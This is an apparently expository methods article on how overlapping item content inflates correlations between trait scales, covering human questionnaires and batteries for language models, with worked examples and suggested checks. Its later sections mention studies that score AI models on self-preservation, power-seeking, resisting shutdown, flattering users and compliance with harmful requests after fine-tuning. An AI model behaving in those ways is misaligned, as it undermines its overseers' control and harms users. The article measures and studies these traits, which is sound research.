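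Noise in two scores weakens the correlation between them, so researchers often correct for unreliability by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. Here, the items within each scale correlate at 0.33 on average, so both alphas are 0.83, and the corrected correlation is 0.375/0.83, or 0.45. The correction makes the error worse because alpha treats the shared content as part of the trait. If the researcher deletes the five items about giving way from one or both scales, the correlation falls to zero.

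A little overlap does little harm, but the correlation rises quickly as the number of shared items grows:

| Shared items in each scale of ten | Correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The false correlation can also be negative. For example, telling a poet that a poem is weak might raise the honesty score and lower the kindness score. Five such items in each scale would produce a correlation of −0.375, or cancel out a real positive correlation of similar size.

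In a larger battery, shared content can look like an underlying dimension. If the scales for ten unrelated traits each include five items about giving way, every pair of scales correlates at 0.375, and a single dimension, which a researcher might well call general agreeableness, accounts for 44% of the variance in the ten scores.

### Overlap in questionnaires for people

Questionnaires that psychologists wrote by hand also overlap. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched a public collection of 459 personality scales for pairs with similar items but dissimilar names. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's items, then flagged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.64 between the scales and below 0.25 between their names. They flagged 164 of about 105,000 possible pairs. Wulff and Mata acknowledge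 that the cutoffs are partly arbitrary, so the flagged pairs themselves are more informative than their number.

The scales in most flagged pairs share items, 3.8 on average. A conscientiousness scale in one questionnaire and an organization scale in another share seven, including "follow a schedule". But the method flagged only 75 of the 3,860 pairs that share one to three items. Seven of the flagged pairs share no items, so a search for exact copies would have missed them. Similar items with different wording can also add to the similarity between scales. For example, a happiness scale includes "feel comfortable with myself", and a forcefulness scale includes "am very pleased with myself".

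Similar text in different tests matters because text can help predict how people's answers correlate. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained an embedding model on correlations from earlier surveys, then used it to predict those in a new survey of 387 people with 246 items. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the actual correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between scales. Without this training, the same model reached only 0.33 for items and about 0.50 for scales. The model that Wulff and Mata trained reached 0.64 for items and 0.63 for scales that were not in its training data, ignoring the sign of the correlations.

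The trained models are better at predicting answers, but not necessarily at finding repeated content. They have learned from people's answers which questions go together, and some questions go together because they measure linked traits, even though they ask different things. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, point out that people's attitudes often correlate strongly across dissimilar topics, and they found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between a diverse set of attitudes. A model may therefore predict a high correlation between two items with different content.

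Ordinary embeddings can also overrate the similarity of sentences that share wording. Before training, Hommel and Arslan's model rated "I often feel blue" about as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26) as to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28). The first two sentences have little in common except the word "often". Two model-written scales that use the same sentence frame could look alike for the same reason.

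How much wording matters also depends on the type of questionnaire. In *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014), text analysis explained most of the variation in surveys from management research, but not the results of a personality test. In Hommel and Arslan's survey, the trained model's predictions correlated with the real figures at 0.75 for items about work and at only 0.34 for items about attitudes. *What are we really measuring?* argues that factor analysis reflects how words go together as much as it reflects psychological processes. The personality test is a counterexample to that general claim, but the management surveys support a narrower one. Factor models generally fitted those surveys better the more the wording determined the correlations, so a good fit is no evidence that two scales have separate content.

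Grit is a well-known case of suspected overlap with conscientiousness. *An Embedding-Based Semantic Analysis Approach* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared the text of a 12-item grit scale with that of a six-item conscientiousness scale. Half of the grit items are about perseverance and half are about keeping the same interests. When the program sorted all the items into two clusters, it grouped the perseverance items with the conscientiousness items and put the items about interests in the other cluster. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 within clusters and 0.29 between them.

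This agrees with an earlier meta-analysis of 66,807 people, in which perseverance correlated with conscientiousness at 0.89 after correction. Two general measures of conscientiousness typically correlate at only 0.63. Huang and colleagues used a gratitude scale as a comparison. It was clearly distinct from conscientiousness, with a similarity of 0.43 within scales and 0.19 between them.

The method gave the expected answer for all three scales, but these have only 24 items in total, and the researchers chose grit because its overlap was already well documented. The result also doesn't show whether people answer the two sets of items alike because the items repeat each other, or whether the items are alike because perseverance is part of conscientiousness.

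### What models' answers have in common

All of these studies tested people. For language models, the broadest evidence comes from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, in which 50 models answered 45 questionnaires. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in their scores, and the next for only 12.0%. Although the questionnaires cover subjects from anxiety to conspiracy beliefs, 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the main dimension at more than 0.5, either positively or negatively. A researcher who looked at only two of these questionnaires could easily have concluded that the two human traits they measure go together in models.

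The researchers think the dimension partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. To test this, they had three psychology students rate items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the dimension, and items that make the respondent look good negatively. Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the differences between items. This supports the idea that a preference for favorable answers can link very different questionnaires, though most of the differences remain unexplained.

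Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit," come from the BIS/BAS scales. In the published version of that questionnaire, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept this order, models high on the dimension were more likely to agree that criticism hurts. That would fit the explanation about inner experience better than the raw signs do, but it would also mean that the analysis of the ratings gave some items the wrong sign.

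The 47.1% also depends on how the researchers scored the questionnaires. For each one, they gave the most weight to items strongly related to a main dimension in the models' own answers, rather than using the usual trait scores. If a tendency such as self-praise affects answers to most questionnaires, this method will tend to capture it each time. The usual trait scores might have less in common.

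Repeated questions could be another cause. The researchers avoided selecting questionnaires that overlapped closely, and they left two more out of the analysis. One was an older version of a questionnaire on inner speech. The other was a near-copy of the Internal Representations Questionnaire, which asks about mental images and inner speech. The near-copy shared 33 of its 36 items with the version they kept.

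The researchers' archive of answers contains 57 pairs of items with identical text. In 35 of these pairs, the two items come from different questionnaires that use the same response scale. For each model, the researchers averaged the answers to one item from each of the 35 pairs, then separately averaged the answers to the other 35 items. Across the 50 models, the two averages correlated at 0.915.

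Most of the 35 pairs probably come from the near-copy rather than from overlap between different questionnaires. Its 33 repeated items must either all have the same response scale as the originals or all have a different one. Only 19 pairs in the archive have different scales, so the 33 items should be among the 35. Since the main analysis left the near-copy out, exact repetition can't explain much of the 47.1%. Rewordings could explain more, because four of the 45 questionnaires measure anxiety or other kinds of distress, and leaving out whole questionnaires does not remove similar questions from those that remain.

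Three other items appeared twice within the same questionnaire, with identical prompts. Of 139 pairs of answers to these items, 70.5% matched exactly, and the correlation between the first and second answers was only 0.55. This variation is expected because the models answered each question in a separate conversation at a temperature of 1.0. A researcher who looks for repeated questions by comparing single answers can therefore miss even an exact copy. Averaging several answers to each question would reduce this risk.

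Two scales that consist mostly of the same questions will correlate strongly even when the models' individual answers vary a good deal from one run to the next, because averaging over many items reduces the effect of that variation. For example, if two sets of answers to the same item correlated at 0.55, and answers to different items correlated at only 0.13, two averages of the same 35 items would correlate at about 0.92.

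### Checking a correlation between two scales

In the invented example, a real link between deference and caution would produce the same correlation of 0.375 if the two traits correlated at 0.525 and shared content did not affect the answers. The table compares the two cases. In both, five items in each scale have similar texts, so 25 of the 100 pairs of items between the scales are similar.

| | Unrelated traits, shared content | Related traits, no shared content |
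|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scales | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average correlation in the 25 similar pairs | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| Average correlation in the other 75 pairs | 0 | 0.105 |
| Correlation after deleting the similar items | 0 | 0.29 |
| The same, corrected for unreliability | 0 | 0.525 |

A researcher can begin by having a program find, for each item in one scale, the most similar item in the other, and then reading the closest pairs. Two scales of ten items have only 100 item pairs, so reading all of them is practical. A battery of 24 scales has 276 pairs of scales, so the program has to choose which item pairs to show, using a similarity threshold set from labeled pairs. For scenarios, it should compare short summaries of the decision being scored as well as the full texts. If scales that correlate don't have more similar items than scales that don't correlate, the correlation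 is more likely to reflect a real link between the traits.

The next check is blind sorting. The researcher mixes the items of both scales, removes their labels, and asks people who did not write them to assign each item to one trait, both or neither, using the definitions of the two traits. The option "both" lets the sorters report overlap. Without it, people in the invented example who recognized the ten distinct items and guessed on the ten about giving way would still put about 15 of the 20 in the intended scale, which sounds like a good result. A real link between the traits is more plausible when the sorters assign nearly every item only to its intended trait. For scenarios, they also need to see the scoring rule, because otherwise they can't tell that one decision counts for two traits.

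The researcher then recalculates the correlation without the overlapping items. It will normally fall somewhat, because shorter scales are noisier. In the table, a real link falls from 0.375 to 0.29 just because each scale has lost half its items. For a fair comparison, the researcher also recalculates the correlation after deleting the same number of other items instead. If both deletions lower the correlation by about the same amount, or if the corrected correlation barely changes, that is evidence of a real link. With 56 models, though, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.26 to 0.26, so a small real link could be indistinguishable from no link.

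Some researchers use the answers to decide which items to remove. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) starts with 240 items and keeps only those with a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others. A loading measures how strongly an item is related to a factor. In the invented example, the items about giving way would load at about 0.77 on a factor for the shared content and at 0.45 on their own trait. The rule would remove them and keep the others, which load at 0.45 on their trait alone. This works only if the analysis finds a separate factor for the shared content. If it extracts too few factors, the shared content and a trait can end up in one factor, and the rule may keep the items about giving way.

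Comparing text similarities with answer correlations uses more of the data. The researcher should include only pairs that take one item from each scale, because items within a scale should correlate anyway. Repeated content is the likely cause if only the similar pairs correlate, but something broader links the scales if dissimilar pairs correlate too. With a real link, the expected correlation for each pair is only 0.105, which is smaller than the sampling error with 56 models, so the researcher has to average over the 75 dissimilar pairs.

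The most demanding check is to repeat the study with independently written items. The new writers should see the definitions but not the old items. If the corrected correlation is about as strong with the new scales, a real link between the traits is much more likely. The researcher should also pair the old deference scale with the new caution scale, and the new deference scale with the old caution scale. If only the combinations with the old caution scale correlate, that scale probably contains the unwanted content. A second language model may write the same overlapping items as the first, because different models often produce similar text, so the researcher should search the new scales for nearest neighbors too.

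Even independently written items usually make one answer look better than the other, so a link that comes from favorable self-description could pass every check so far. One way to test for this is to write items where the answer that counts toward the trait has an obvious downside, such as "I tell a friend that a business plan is bad even when it spoils the evening" for honesty. Another is to offer two answers that people rate as equally attractive. A real link should remain when neither answer looks better.

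Behavior in ordinary conversations gives a more independent test. The study of 25 models also used 20 natural requests that invite the relevant behavior without requiring it, sampled five answers to each from every model, and had 151 people rate a subset of the answers. If deference and caution correlate in questionnaires but not in these conversations, the link may exist only in how models describe themselves. However, a rater's overall impression of an answer can influence their ratings of several traits, so different people should rate the two traits.

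### Traits that overlap in meaning

Deleting shared items can leave a test without part of the trait it is meant to measure. Giving in belongs to agreeableness as well as to deference, and an agreeableness scale without it measures something narrower. *Self-report measures of subjective time* describes psychological concepts as areas rather than points, so we should expect questionnaires about neighboring concepts to overlap. It also notes that measures with similar wording are not necessarily interchangeable for a given purpose. *Beyond redundancy* warns that researchers who think mainly about redundancy can mistake distinct concepts for needless duplicates.

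This is a good reason to keep the items, but not to treat the resulting correlation as a discovery. People's salaries correlate with their total incomes partly because income includes salary. In the same way, a correlation between full scales for agreeableness and deference partly reflects the decision to count giving in as part of both traits. The correlation can't show that models which give in to users are also trusting or forgiving.

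The researcher can keep both full scales and report their correlation with and without the shared items. The difference shows how much the correlation depends on how the traits are defined. For a claim about how the two traits are related, it is enough to leave the shared items out of one scale. For example, agreeableness could keep its items about giving in while deference is scored without them. The researcher can also score giving in separately and correlate it with the rest of each trait. The researcher should decide which items are shared before looking at the answers, because otherwise it is easy to keep deleting items until the correlation looks right.

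If the deletion leaves almost nothing of one trait, the two names may refer to the same trait. Evidence from other measures can help decide whether they do. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends predicting in advance which other measures should correlate equally with two scales and which should not. For example, a deference scale should predict how often a model withdraws a correct answer in a real conversation, and a caution scale should predict how often an agent asks before it deletes a file. If both scales predict both behaviors equally well, there is little reason to keep them separate.

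Merging scales can also put different traits under the same name. When Wulff and Mata regrouped their 459 scales under 150 names, 18 pairs of similar scales had dissimilar names, and 136 pairs of dissimilar scales had similar ones. Using only 68 names reduced the first number to 13 but raised the second to 215. In a test battery for language models, one broad label such as "misaligned" could hide the difference between an agent that resists shutdown and one that flatters its user.

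### Trait scales for fine-tuned models

Hunter and colleagues, who scored altered versions of three models on 24 generated scales, checked for overlap by filtering out questions that also measured other traits. Their filter resembles blind sorting, with a judge model in place of people. But it scored reference answers, so it could miss overlap that appears only in the altered models' answers.

After this filtering, changing one trait still moved the others, on average by about a quarter as much as it moved the trait itself. Hunter and colleagues expect this for some pairs, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, which they call intrinsically related. They also found strong effects between traits that seem unrelated.

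The side effects were similar across models. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on example answers, the side effects in the other two models predicted those in the third with a rank correlation of 0.71. This is good evidence that the effects are not just noise, but it doesn't rule out overlap between the tests, because all three models answered the same questions.

Comparing training methods is more informative. The researchers used both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, which used the judge's score for the target trait as the reward. The test questions were the same, so shared content should have produced similar side effects under both methods, but the side effects of the two methods correlated at only 0.42. Shared content should also produce similar effects in both directions. If training for spitefulness changes how a model reasons, training for that reasoning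 style should change spitefulness about as much. For fine-tuning on examples, the effects in the two directions correlated at only 0.18.

Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effects of fine-tuning on examples. However, each combination of trait, method and model ran only once, and noise lowers such correlations. For reinforcement learning, the effects in the two directions correlated at 0.56, so overlap could matter more there.

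Scores on two traits can also move together when the traits aren't linked and their tests share no questions. Hunter and colleagues found that training changed models in characteristic ways whatever trait it targeted, an effect they call drift. If nearly every kind of training makes a model slightly more punitive and less caring, those two traits will correlate across versions. Subtracting the average change on each trait, separately for each model and training method, should remove much of this correlation. The same judge model also scored all the traits, and a bias toward an answer may improve that answer's scores on several of them. Using a different judge for each trait in a pair would test for this bias.

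Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on a standardized scale. Both traits could involve going along with what someone asks, so shared content may explain some of this effect. But the same training lowered agreeableness and care for users, which is hard to explain if the cooperation questions just rewarded being agreeable. To test for overlap, a researcher could train instead on new cooperation questions in which nobody asks the model for anything, such as how to divide a task fairly between two agents. If compliance with harmful requests still rises, overlap in the questions is a much less likely cause.
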